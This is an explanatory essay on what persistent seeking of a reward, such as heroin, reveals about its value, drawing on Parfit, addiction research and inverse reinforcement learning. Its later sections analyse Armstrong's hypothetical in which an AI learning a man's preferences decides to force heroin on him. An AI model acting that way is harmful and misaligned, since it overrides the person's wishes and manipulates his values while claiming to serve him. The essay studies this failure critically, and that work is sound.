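# What persistent pursuit of a reward shows about its value when the reward is unavailable

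## The question and the terms it needs

People who study behaviour often judge how much something is worth to a person or an animal by how hard and how long they pursue it. This is harder to judge when the thing is unavailable. Suppose someone injects a man with heroin against his will, though he would normally avoid it. He then looks desperately for more, and keeps looking through days when there is none to find. His search does not clearly show how good or bad heroin is for him.

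His behavior has at least two possible explanations. Getting heroin may have become very good for him, so he pursues it as people pursue other very good things. Or getting heroin may be nothing special, but going without it has become very bad, and he is trying to escape that. The case comes from *Heroin model*, a forum post about AI systems that learn people's preferences by watching them. A commenter there asked, in effect, why seeking the drug should count as evidence of a high reward with it when it could equally be evidence of a negative reward without it. The same question arises when the observer is a person.

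### Having, lacking and never wanting

To keep the readings apart, we can distinguish the value to the man of having the drug (H), of lacking it while he wants it (L), and of never having wanted it (N). To illustrate with invented numbers, let an ordinary day in the life without the injection count as neither good nor bad, so that N = 0. If heroin has become very good for him, we might have H = 10 and L = 0. If its absence has become very bad, we might have H = 0 and L = −10. Either way, he gains 10 by getting the drug. This gain, H − L, is the value difference, and a man who seeks sensibly would respond to it. The readings disagree about levels, meaning how good or bad each situation is in itself.

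Which quantities matter depends on the decision. Somebody deciding whether to give him a dose tonight needs only H − L, setting aside later harms. Somebody deciding whether to inject him in the first place needs H − N, which is 10 in the first set of numbers and 0 in the second, and should also consider L − N, since the supply could run out. For a doctor who could cure him, N is only an approximate guide, because a cured man still has his memories and perhaps some of his habits, so he differs from a man who never wanted the drug.

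In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagined a case that separates the three quantities almost completely. He injects you with an addictive drug, and every morning after that you wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if you do not satisfy it within an hour. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful. Parfit gives you ample supplies, and you spend your days as you did before. Judged by how the days feel, H is about equal to N, or slightly lower because you have to remember to carry the drug, and L (after the first hour) is far below both. Yet an observer would see you strongly pursue the drug every morning.

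Parfit was arguing against theories on which a life goes better the more total desire-fulfilment it contains. Such a theory implies that Parfit does you a favour by making you addicted, since he gives you a long run of very strong desires and the means to fulfil each one. He found that implausible, and preferred theories that count only a person's preferences about their life as a whole, or about some large part of it. You would prefer not to become addicted, and afterwards you would prefer to be rid of the addiction. A defender of the summing theory can still insist that each fulfilled desire is a good, in which case H is well above N. So the numbers assigned to H, L and N depend partly on a theory of what makes a life go well.

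Parfit argues against repairing the theory by ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain intensely wants to be out of that state and would prefer not to have that desire, so a theory that ignored unwanted desires would imply that great pain is not bad for them. Similarly, the man looking for heroin may not want his craving, but it may still be a response to something really bad, so an observer cannot simply exclude it from the evidence.

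The inference under test is that if an agent pursues something strongly and for a long time, whether or not the agent gets it, then having it is a large positive reward for that agent. This makes one claim about the reward's size and another about its sign, and the evidence could support either one alone, or neither. For example, the man may go back to the same street corner out of habit, or because he feels drawn to it when he sees it, even though the drug does little for him and he suffers little without it.

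### Reward, preference and reinforcement

"Reward" is the most troublesome word in this area. *Reward Mechanisms of the Brain*, a textbook chapter, lists three related but separable meanings: something we like, something we want, and something that serves as a reinforcer in learning. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (Koob, 2013) uses the word for a stimulus that both makes a response more likely and feels good. That definition assumes that a reward's value is positive. In *Reward and Punishment*, a chapter on animal behaviour, "reward" means a situation better than the current one and "punishment" a worse one, so a move from terrible to merely bad would count as rewarding. To ask whether a reward's value is positive or negative, we need a more neutral sense, in which a reward is any outcome an agent works for, pleasant or not.

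Formal models represent reward as a number. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys a framework in which an agent who takes action *a* in state *s* receives the reward r(s, a). The agent chooses actions to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Rewards can be negative. A chess program, for instance, might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

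A preference is a comparison between alternatives, whereas a desire can be for a single thing. The usual sign of a preference is that the person would choose one alternative over the other. Utility represents preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes, and economists also assign utilities to gambles over outcomes. Having more utility in this sense does not have to mean being happier. Rawat and Rust use "reward" and "utility" for the same function, which is common and does no harm as long as readers don't take either word to mean pleasure.

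Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by its consequences. Positive reinforcement works by adding something, as when a rat presses a lever more often because food follows. Negative reinforcement works by removing or preventing something unpleasant, as when a person starts taking aspirin at the first sign of a headache. It is not a form of punishment. According to Koob, removing the bad emotional state of drug withdrawal can be reinforcing, so a dose may reinforce drug taking by ending that state. Both processes make the behaviour more likely, so counting how often someone takes a drug does not distinguish them.

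### Craving, extinction and inference from behaviour

*Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction* (Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues, 2026) defines craving as an intense, lasting and involuntary desire for a particular substance or behaviour, and acknowledges that researchers still dispute the definition. In ordinary English, the word also covers a fasting person's desire for food and an isolated person's desire for company, neither of which means that anything is wrong with them. According to the paper, craving in addiction differs because it persists whether or not the person is deprived, takes priority over other rewards, and is unwanted.

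The word "craving" leaves open which reading of the heroin case is right. *Craving in Opioid Use Disorder* reports a definition that includes both, on which the person feels compelled to use the drug because of the memory of its pleasant effects, and this memory comes on top of a negative emotional state. A patient who says "I crave it" has not said how much each contributes. Some theorists favor one reading. *Neuroclinical Framework for the Role of Stress in Addiction* quotes a view on which the defining feature of dependence on a thing is feeling bad in its absence. On that view, one can measure the degree of dependence by how bad the person feels, or by how difficult or effortful it is to do without the thing. I don't expect these two measures always to agree, since a habit can be hard to break even when its absence doesn't hurt much.

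In the psychology of learning, extinction is a procedure in which the experimenter withholds a reward that used to follow a response. Psychologists also use the word for the resulting decline in responding, which can be slow or incomplete. In *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, people who had been earning a reward by exerting the right amount of force then got no reward for five minutes. Most made fewer such responses as the five minutes went on, but only six got down to zero or close to it.

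Inverse reinforcement learning is the formal version of inferring what someone values from what they do. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour or from its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns a lot of it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the inverse problem and gave it two uses. An engineer can use it to have a machine learn a skill from examples, and a scientist can use it to try to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. The heroin question falls under the second use. The paper assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal for the agent, which is a strong assumption to make about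 a man with an addiction.

### Four ways to be unavailable

A reward can be unavailable in several senses, and they leave an observer with different evidence.

A smoker on a long flight knows that she cannot smoke and when she will be able to again. She may fidget, count the hours and head straight for the exit after landing, which is all seeking of a sort. Her not smoking on the plane is no evidence of indifference, because she has no real option to smoke there.

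A shopper who wrongly believes the shop is shut will stay at home even if he wants bread. An observer who knows the shop is open, but doesn't know what the shopper believes, will conclude that he does not much want bread. A mistaken belief can also keep behaviour going. An animal in extinction may keep pressing a lever that no longer produces food because it has not yet learned that the food has stopped. Its pressing then reflects its expectation of food as well as the food's value to it.

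Then there is the patient who gets half the dose she wants. Here the reward does arrive, only in too small a quantity, and she goes on asking for more. Half a dose might leave her midway between H and L. It might also do almost nothing for her, or nearly everything, and her asking does not settle which. (Parfit's addict never meets this problem, because the supplies are ample by stipulation.)

No action can change the past, so someone who wants it changed may do nothing observable to pursue this, however much it matters to them. They might apologise or try to make amends, but then they are pursuing forgiveness or repair, which they can sometimes get.

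One person can face several kinds of unavailability in a week. A man looking for heroin may find that his dealer is away until Friday, wrongly conclude that nobody else in town sells it, and then on Friday get less than he wanted. If he searches less on Wednesday than on Monday, the most likely explanation is that his beliefs about whether he can get it have changed. The drug may be worth as much to him as before.

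### Who relies on the inference

Economists infer preferences from choices partly to measure welfare. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. Because the tax had varied little, economists had no record of what happens when it falls. They estimated what consumers wanted from how people bought and traded cars under the high tax, then calculated how most citizens would fare under other tax rates. Comparing a person's life with one in which he never wanted the good is seldom interesting for cars, but it is for cigarettes. If a smoker buys a packet mainly to stop feeling bad, the price he will pay reflects H − L, and an economist who counts that amount as the benefit of cigarettes existing has used the wrong baseline.

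Clinicians face the question whenever a patient reports craving, which has been one of the criteria for substance use disorders in the American diagnostic manual since 2013. Allache and colleagues report that changes in the intensity of craving can predict drug use within hours and relapse over years, though not in every case. Clinicians can make these predictions without knowing whether the craving aims at pleasure or at relief, but they plausibly need to know this to choose a treatment. *Addiction spectrum disorder* presents compulsive seeking as behaviour that people no longer perform for its rewarding consequences but solely to escape bad ones. A clinician who accepts this has reason to treat the bad states directly, whereas one who thinks the patient still finds the drug intensely good might look first for something to compete with it.

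Scientists who study animal welfare cannot ask animals what matters to them, so they test what the animals will work for. If a hen will push a heavy door to reach a resource, that is a reason to think the resource matters to her. But a farmer also needs to know whether she is suffering in her present cage, and she may instead be doing tolerably well and pushing towards something better. Whether a hen that has never encountered the resource is missing anything is a further question.

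Designers use inverse reinforcement learning when they cannot write down the reward they want a machine to pursue. Rawat and Rust give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the routes it recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better by the developers' measure. A mistake about levels would do little damage there, since a traveller who opens the app has to take some route and needs only the best one available. It would do more damage in a system that could also influence what people come to want, because that system would need some estimate of N. The man's search for heroin does not provide one by itself, however long it lasts, because it begins only after the injection.

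## Why choices reveal differences in value and not a zero point

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people choose, without assuming anything about how much satisfaction goods give them. If a shopper buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money, her choice reveals that she prefers tea. If her choices are consistent, an economist who sees enough of them can rank her options from best to worst. He can then assign numbers to the options, but any numbers in the right order will do. Tea, coffee and water could get 3, 2 and 1, or −1, −50 and −51, and both sets would fit her choices equally well.

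This method shows only that, for the man looking for heroin, having the drug (H) ranks above lacking it while he wants it (L). An observer needs richer choices to learn how far above L H ranks.

### What gambles add

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, we can represent them as maximising expected utility. These utilities are much less arbitrary than the numbers for tea and coffee. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) restates the result that only positive affine transformations, which replace each utility u with a·u + b, where a is greater than 0, leave all preferences among gambles unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. The larger of two temperature differences in Celsius is also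 the larger in Fahrenheit, but the two scales put zero at different temperatures.

Gambles could show how the value of half a dose compares with the values of no dose (L) and a full dose (H) for the patient who gets only half and keeps asking for more. Suppose she is indifferent between half a dose for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of a full dose and a 30 per cent chance of none. The value of half a dose is then seven-tenths of the way from L to H. That is 7 if H = 10 and L = 0, −3 if H = 0 and L = −10, and −8 if H = −5 and L = −15. She would accept and refuse the same gambles in all three cases.

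The same is true of the man's search for heroin. Suppose the effort of reaching a dealer subtracts 6 from the value he ends up with. If having heroin is worth 10 to him and lacking it is worth 0, he ends up at 4 by going and at 0 by staying home. If the values are 0 and −10, he ends up at −6 or −10, and if they are −5 and −15, at −11 or −15. Going leaves him 4 better off in each case, so he goes. If the effort subtracted 12, he would stay home in each case. With the last pair of values, he is badly off even when he has heroin, but he looks for it just as hard.

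### Behaviour over many steps

Suppose the man now collects a reward every day and tries to maximise the total, with a reward counting nine-tenths as much as the same reward a day earlier. Adding 5 to every day's reward adds 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on, a total of 50, to every plan he could follow, so the best plan is still the best. Multiplying every reward by 3 triples every plan's total, which also leaves their order unchanged.

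Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that adding the same constant to every state's reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment built on those states, whatever the actions do and however heavily the agent discounts the future. They describe the constant as background reward that the agent gets for free. They also note that if every state has the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. So no amount of behaviour can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, and an observer can reject that hypothesis only by judging it implausible.

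The level of value is hard to determine even for a computer that already knows the rewards. Suppose a program finds the correct value of every state and then adds a constant C to all of them. Rawat and Rust note that the two sides of the equation defining those values then differ by only (1 − β)C, where β is the discount factor. At β = 0.99, if every value is 100 too high, the two sides differ by only 1. This does little harm in their field, because the shifted values lead to the same actions.

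Adding one constant everywhere is the simplest case of potential shaping, a family of reward changes that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is again the discount factor. The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses it on leaving. Over a whole course of events, these amounts cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is subtracted from every plan's total.

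Suppose the man is always in one of three states: at home, on the street, or dosed. At home he can stay in or go out. Once on the street he always gets a dose, and after the dose he returns home. Each move of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ = 0.9. The table gives three sets of rewards for his moves.

| Move | Good dose | Bad home | Good walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | −10 | 0 |
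| Home to street | −1 | −20 | 7.1 |
| Street to dose | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dose to home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total if he always goes out | 26.2 | −73.8 | 26.2 |
| Total if he always stays in | 0 | −100 | 0 |

The "bad home" column comes from the "good dose" column by giving home a potential of 100 and the other two states a potential of 90. For example, the reward for staying at home changes by 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10. The "good walk" column comes from giving the street a potential of 9 and the other states 0.

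In all three columns, going out is worth 26.2 more than staying in, so the man goes out. In the first, the dose is good and home is neutral. In the second, nothing in his life is ever better than neutral, and a dose gives him a brief break from something bad. In the third, the dose itself is worth nothing and he is rewarded for setting out. Watching him for years in this environment would not help to choose between them. The ambiguity therefore covers which part of the pursuit is rewarding, as well as whether the reward is positive. (The potentials here belong to places. Shifts that differ between conditions of the man himself, such as being addicted or not, need separate treatment.)

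### What an observer can narrow down

How precisely an observer can identify an agent's reward depends on what the observer sees. Skalse and colleagues work this out for several kinds of evidence, assuming an unlimited amount. An agent that always acts optimally shows which actions are best but not how much better they are, so the compatible rewards form an even larger family than potential shaping allows. An agent that makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they lose more reward, reveals more. Its behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and any redistribution of an action's reward among its possible results that keeps the average the same.

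*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces a matching theorem to economics work by Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The theorem is that, in a standard model of an agent with noisy choices, two reward functions produce the same behaviour in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results of this kind from finite sets of states to general ones, such as positions in continuous space. It also shows that, for rewards built from a fixed set of features, the squared error of the estimate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But the error measure gives little weight to features that hardly affect behaviour, so this result doesn't guarantee that more data will find the zero point.

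A better remedy is to change the environment. Amin and Singh imagine an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value, to a lesser degree, a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. By moving the walls, an experimenter can learn that y is rewarding too, and that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still had an error of more than 5 on the square it estimated least accurately.

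An experimenter who could build any environment could learn more. She could find the agent's best and worst states by offering direct choices between states, then offer each remaining state against a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until the agent was indifferent. Amin and Singh prove that this recovers the whole reward function to any desired accuracy, in few experiments, on a scale where the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. This has the same limit as the half-dose method, which works the same way, because the agent may find even its best state terrible.

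Amin and Singh call the remaining ambiguity superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents as units. They are right if the aim is to predict behaviour. Skalse and colleagues make the more careful claim that an ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function compatible with the evidence gives the same answer. A person deciding whether to inject the man needs to compare H with N, the value of never having wanted heroin. After the injection, the man only chooses between having heroin and lacking it, so reward functions that fit his choices equally well can disagree about N by any amount.

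The ambiguity remains when an observer watches several agents. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) describes it among players who respond to one another, and notes that an observer sometimes cannot tell from the set of rewards compatible with their behavior whether the players are cooperating or have directly opposed interests.

### When the agent does not discount steadily

The results so far mostly assume exponential discounting, in which each extra day of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction. People often seem to discount hyperbolically, so that a reward's weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30, and going home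 0. A reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t).

Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying, exercise comes immediately and the results one step later, so carrying on is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better. A resolute agent sticks to its first plan and exercises. A naive one buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that it would go home, so it never buys. All three have the same rewards, so an observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is will misread the purchase or the failure to exercise.

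Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward only up to modified forms of potential shaping. They also prove that, in nearly every environment where episodes must end, any true reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but would make a different course of action best for an exponential discounter. This holds unless the observed agent and the exponential discounter discount the first step of delay equally. So if the man discounts hyperbolically, his behaviour may not even show what he would do if he discounted the future at a constant rate.

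### The option to stop

Adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged only if the agent can't affect how many rewards it collects. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, gives the condition that the length of the episode must be fixed or otherwise controlled. If the agent can end the episode, the constant changes its behaviour.

Suppose a guest at a dinner with three hours left can leave whenever she likes, and leaving is worth 0 to her. If each hour is worth 2, staying is worth 6 and she stays. If we subtract 5 from the value of each hour, staying is worth −9 and she leaves. Her staying therefore looks like evidence that the dinner has positive value for her.

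Her staying is evidence that the hours have positive value for her only if leaving is worth 0. If leaving means a long walk in the rain to a cold flat, worth −20, she will stay through three hours worth −3 each, because −9 is better than −20. If r is the value of an hour and E is the value of leaving, her staying to the end rather than leaving at once shows that 3r is greater than E. We can infer the sign of r from this if we set E at 0, but her behaviour doesn't show that E is 0.

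The formal results have the same feature. Skalse and colleagues define a terminal state as one where the reward is 0 for ever, and they require its potential to be 0 as well, which blocks the constant shift. In one of their cases, the agent compares stretches of experience of any length, including zero. If the observer also knows precisely how noisy the comparisons are, the comparisons determine the exact reward of every possible move, including its sign. An empty stretch has a total reward of 0 by definition, so comparing another stretch with it shows whether that stretch's total reward is positive or negative.

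Economists often set the zero point by explicit assumption. Kang explains that if the analyst sets the reward of one "anchor" action to 0 in every state, behaviour then determines all the other rewards. He calls this a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also uses a normalisation to pick one reward function from a set that fit the behaviour equally well. It would be a mistake to read the signs of the resulting rewards as facts about welfare. If an analyst in the three-state example set the reward to 0 for staying at home and for the only available move in each of the other states, Kang's method would return the "good walk" column, in which heroin is worth nothing.

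For a person, dreamless sleep may be the closest thing to an empty stretch of experience. Suppose the man could sleep through a week without heroin, and that we count sleep as 0. If his values for having and lacking heroin are (10, 0), he has no reason to care whether he sleeps or stays awake that week. If they are (0, −10), he should give up a lot to sleep. We could also offer him sleep just after a dose, which he should refuse if his values are (10, 0) and be indifferent to if they are (0, −10). These choices could distinguish the two pairs of values, but observing more of his searching could not.

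But the test has problems. He might choose sleep because he expects the craving to have faded when he wakes, or refuse it because he is afraid of being robbed. Someone could also deny that unconsciousness is neutral, and then whether an experience counted as good or bad would depend on the value they gave to unconsciousness. And a person who can't skip or shorten any of their time can still have good and bad days. So a willingness to stop may be evidence of where the zero point is, but it can't be what makes an experience good or bad.

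### Whether vigour shows a positive reward

How fast an agent works might seem to reveal the zero point. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan and his colleagues have modelled vigour as a trade-off between effort and lost time. In a simple version, an animal has to press a stiff lever to get out of a box. Pressing in T seconds takes k/T in effort, so faster presses are harder. Outside, the animal earns an average reward of ρ per second, so it loses ρT by taking T seconds to press. The sum of effort and lost reward is smallest when T = √(k/ρ). The animal should therefore press faster when ρ is higher, and it has no reason to hurry if ρ is zero or negative, so fast pressing would show that ρ is positive.

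But this model sets the value of time in the box at 0. If that time is worth b per second instead, taking time T over a press loses (ρ − b)T, and the best time is √(k/(ρ − b)). With k = 1, the animal takes half a second whether life outside is worth 4 and the box 0, outside 0 and the box −4, or outside −6 and the box −10, because the difference is always 4. Similarly, someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away very quickly, though all they gain is avoiding a burn.

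An animal may be hungry, frightened or bored in a box that contains no food and no shocks, so 0 is a reasonable value for what the experimenter delivers but a much less reasonable one for how the animal feels. Assuming 0 is even harder to justify for an addicted person, because we want to find out how bad it is to be without the drug. Vigour is useful evidence about a difference between two rates of reward, measured against effort, but relief can produce that difference as easily as pleasure can.

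Another candidate is the prediction error, the amount by which things turn out better or worse than the agent expected. Unlike the zero of a reward, its zero stays the same when we add 5 to every reward, because the agent's expectations also rise by enough to cancel the change. However, a prediction error of 0 means only that things went as expected. A man who correctly expects a miserable day has a prediction error of 0 all day, so we can't tell from it whether the day was good or bad for him.

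### How large a reward is

Choices also don't reveal the absolute size of value differences, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no choice. An observer can interpret a value difference of 10 only by comparing it with another value difference.

Money is the most familiar. If the man pays £40 for a dose, then H − L is at least as large as the value to him of whatever else he would have done with £40. This may be a great deal if he is poor and very little if he is rich. With effort, a hen's push against a heavy door compares what is behind the door with the unpleasantness of pushing, which is greater for a weak hen. A rival good can serve too. If the man skips a meal to get heroin, he values the dose more than the meal, but a drug that dulls appetite could bring this about by making the meal worth less. (Comparing sizes between two people takes further assumptions.)

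Persistence alone adds little to such an estimate. Suppose a night's search takes effort that the man counts as a loss of 1, and he thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of success. If he goes out, H − L must be more than 10. If he goes out again on the thirtieth night, with the same effort and the same beliefs, this still shows only that H − L is more than 10. That minimum would be higher if the search had become harder or he had become less hopeful. If he had been overconfident all along, and thought he had an even chance each night, all thirty nights would show only that H − L is more than 2.

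People don't make the same choice every time, so an observer also needs an account of the agent's errors. In the standard model that Rawat and Rust describe, the chance of choosing an option depends on its value divided by a noise scale, σ. With two options, the odds of choosing heroin over going without are exp((H − L)/σ) to 1. If the man chooses heroin on 88 nights out of 100, then (H − L)/σ is about 2, but H − L could be 2 with σ = 1, or 20 with σ = 10. If he starts going out more regularly, heroin may have come to matter more to him, or he may have fewer other things on his mind. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* makes the same point about travellers, whose choices fit larger rewards equally well if the noise is larger too.

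It is also an open question what the noise represents. Economists usually treat it as reasons for the choice that the agent can see but the observer can't, such as rain or a visiting friend. Some machine-learning models instead assume that the agent prefers to vary its behaviour, though Rawat and Rust doubt that people have this preference. Kang proves that the two accounts predict exactly the same data when their scales are matched.

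Errors can make it easier to infer how much more someone values one option than another. A man who never errs and values heroin more than the alternative will choose it every time, whether the difference is 1 or 1,000. If he errs less often when more is at stake, the frequency of his errors is evidence of the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in his choices, which the observer usually has to assume.

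Some of these assumptions will be wrong. Skalse and Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that every realistic model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences will contain some error, and they cite experiments in which a mistaken model led to large errors in the inferred reward. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that this approach allows degenerate solutions, even if the observer favours simple explanations. One such solution reverses the sign of every reward and treats the man as reliably choosing whatever is worst for him. It fits his search for heroin perfectly, so an observer has to reject it on grounds other than his behaviour.

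## The forced-heroin model and values that change with the person's state

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published the forced-heroin model in 2016. It concerns cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to maximise a person's reward while working out what that reward is. Armstrong wanted to show that such a system could treat the person's preferences as fixed and still end up manipulating them. The model is small enough to go through completely, and it includes the inference that a reward has high value because someone seeks it strongly.

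### How the AI comes to force heroin

In *Heroin model*, an AI system can either force heroin on a man or leave him alone. The man then strongly seeks heroin, seeks it, is indifferent to it, avoids it, or strongly avoids it. These responses have almost no value in themselves and matter only as evidence of what he prefers. He will strongly seek heroin if the AI forces it on him, and moderately avoid it if the AI leaves him alone.

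The AI tries to maximise the man's utility function without knowing what it is. It considers five simple candidates, U(++), U(+), U(0), U(−) and U(−−), which run from a strong preference for heroin to a strong preference against it. Under U(++), forcing heroin scores 2 and leaving him alone scores −2. Under U(−), the scores are −1 and 1. The AI also considers compound candidates, which contain one preference for each of its two actions. Under U(++,−), for example, the man strongly prefers heroin if the AI has forced it on him and mildly prefers to avoid it if not. Five of the 25 possible pairs repeat a simple candidate, as U(+,+) repeats U(+), so 20 are new.

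The AI also needs an assumption about how utility functions lead to behaviour. Armstrong gives it the simplest one, that the man is rational, so he seeks or avoids heroin as strongly as he prefers to have or avoid it.

At first the AI knows only that people tend to think heroin is bad, so it gives U(−−) and U(−) a probability of 0.45 each. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to U(++), the expected utility of forcing heroin would be 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, and that of leaving him alone would be 1.15, so the AI leaves him alone.

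Now suppose that before acting, the AI learns how people behave, including how this man would respond to each of its possible actions. It rejects U(−−) and U(−), because under both he would avoid heroin after the injection. Only U(++,−) fits his responses to both actions. U(++,−) gives forcing heroin a score of 2 and leaving him alone a score of 1, so the AI forces heroin on him. By the AI's reckoning, this does not change what he wants, because his utility function always included a preference about what should happen if he were injected.

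Armstrong attributes the problem to the AI's wrong model of the man's rationality. On his account, the injection overwrites what the man really values, and the man would seek heroin afterwards whatever he had valued before, so his search is no evidence about his values. The AI can't discover this by watching him, because a complicated enough utility function makes any behaviour rational. Its treatment of him gets worse as it learns to predict him more accurately.

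### Where strength of seeking becomes a level of value

The man's two responses suggest that he is much better off with heroin than without it once he has been injected, but slightly better off without it if the AI leaves him alone. Neither response shows how having heroin after the injection (H) compares with never having wanted it (N), which is the comparison the AI has to make to decide whether to inject him.

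The model fills the gap when it scores U(++,−). It counts a strong preference that the man gets to satisfy as 2 and a mild one as 1. This turns a strength of preference, which is a difference between two outcomes, into a level, and the AI then compares the levels across the two branches.

The rule behind this seems to be that a satisfied preference and a frustrated one are equally far from 0, on opposite sides, as they are in the simple candidates. If we complete U(++,−) in the same way, the injected man is at 2 with heroin and −2 without it, and the man left alone is at 1 without heroin and would be at −1 with it. The differences are 4 and 2, and the zero is halfway between having and lacking heroin in each branch. The man's behaviour fits these differences just as well if we put the zeros somewhere else, as the table does.

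| What counts as 0 in each branch | Injected, with heroin | Left alone, without heroin | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between having and lacking heroin | 2 | 1 | Forces heroin |
| The worse of the two | 4 | 2 | Forces heroin |
| The better of the two | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Lacking heroin | 4 | 0 | Forces heroin |
| Having heroin | 0 | 2 | Leaves him alone |

Even under the halfway rule, forcing heroin on the man is right only if he will usually have the heroin he later seeks. If he has it for a fraction q of the time, his average score is 2q − 2(1 − q), or 4q − 2, which exceeds 1 only when q is above three-quarters. The model includes the forced dose but not what follows, even though its evidence for the strong preference is his desperate search for another dose.

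The problem depends less on irrationality than Armstrong's diagnosis suggests. One commenter on the post described two drugs. The first, much like Parfit's, has no effect except to cure its own very bad withdrawal symptoms. The second is much more enjoyable than you expected. Someone could rationally avoid either drug at first and eagerly seek it later. Injecting them with the second might do them good, but injecting them with the first would not. An AI with a correct model of the person's rationality could still confuse the two cases.

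Another commenter replaced the heroin with a sock. Someone given a single sock may go looking for another, which he wouldn't otherwise have done, and this is harmless. The choices follow the same pattern in both cases, so the heroin case must be bad because of facts about heroin and the man's life that the model leaves out.

### Subtracting 1000 from one branch

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any choices or give anyone a reason to treat the man differently. A commenter on *Heroin model* pointed out that adding a constant to only one branch is more serious.

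Suppose the man's utility is U1 if the AI gives him heroin and U2 if it doesn't. A second utility function is U1 − 1000 if the AI gives him heroin and U2 if it doesn't. The man chooses only what to do after the AI has acted, and by then the 1000 has been subtracted from all his options or from none of them. So the two functions predict the same behaviour. But if U1 is usually higher than U2, the AI should inject him under the first function and leave him alone under the second. With the model's scores, forcing heroin on him is worth 2 under the first function and −998 under the second, while leaving him alone is worth 1 under both.

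The AI's choice of function therefore depends on the probabilities it started with. The commenter concluded that Armstrong's set-up leaves the AI's behaviour undefined. This is a gap in the argument, because the man's responses fit the version with 2 and the version with −998 equally well. The ambiguity fails Skalse and colleagues' test for harmlessness, because the compatible functions imply different choices in the decision the AI has to make.

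### Whether he tries to change branch

The commenter also described a case in which the man's behaviour would distinguish the two functions. Suppose the AI causes some event X, such as a light coming on in his room, whenever it gives him heroin, and his preferences depend on X. If he can reach the switch, he can choose between branches as well as within them. A rational man whose utility is U1 with the light on and a lower U2 with it off will try to turn it on. If his utility with the light on is U1 − 1000, he will try to keep it off. If he does neither, the two branches are probably about equally good for him, and the AI has no reason to affect X.

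Becoming addicted is a real event that switches branches, as the light does in the artificial example, and people have some control over it. They can refuse a first dose or seek treatment, and these choices are better evidence about H − N than any amount of searching by someone already addicted.

Armstrong's model already includes a little of this evidence, because the man moderately avoids heroin if the AI leaves him alone. If he knows that taking it would make him addicted, he may be avoiding addiction, which would be some evidence that N is higher than H. The AI doesn't count this as evidence because in U(++,−) the AI's own action switches the branches, and the man can't affect that action. It treats his avoidance as a mild dislike of heroin that applies only while nobody has injected him.

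But the test works only if the man knows what the other branch is like, and someone who has never been addicted may badly misjudge this. He also has to be able to act. If he doesn't try to prevent an injection he doesn't know is coming, this isn't evidence that he would be indifferent to it. His answer may also depend on when we ask. Before the injection he might pay to avoid addiction, and afterwards he might pay to avoid being cured. A rational man with one unchanging utility function could make both choices if moving between the states were bad enough in itself, but so could a man whose values the injection had replaced.

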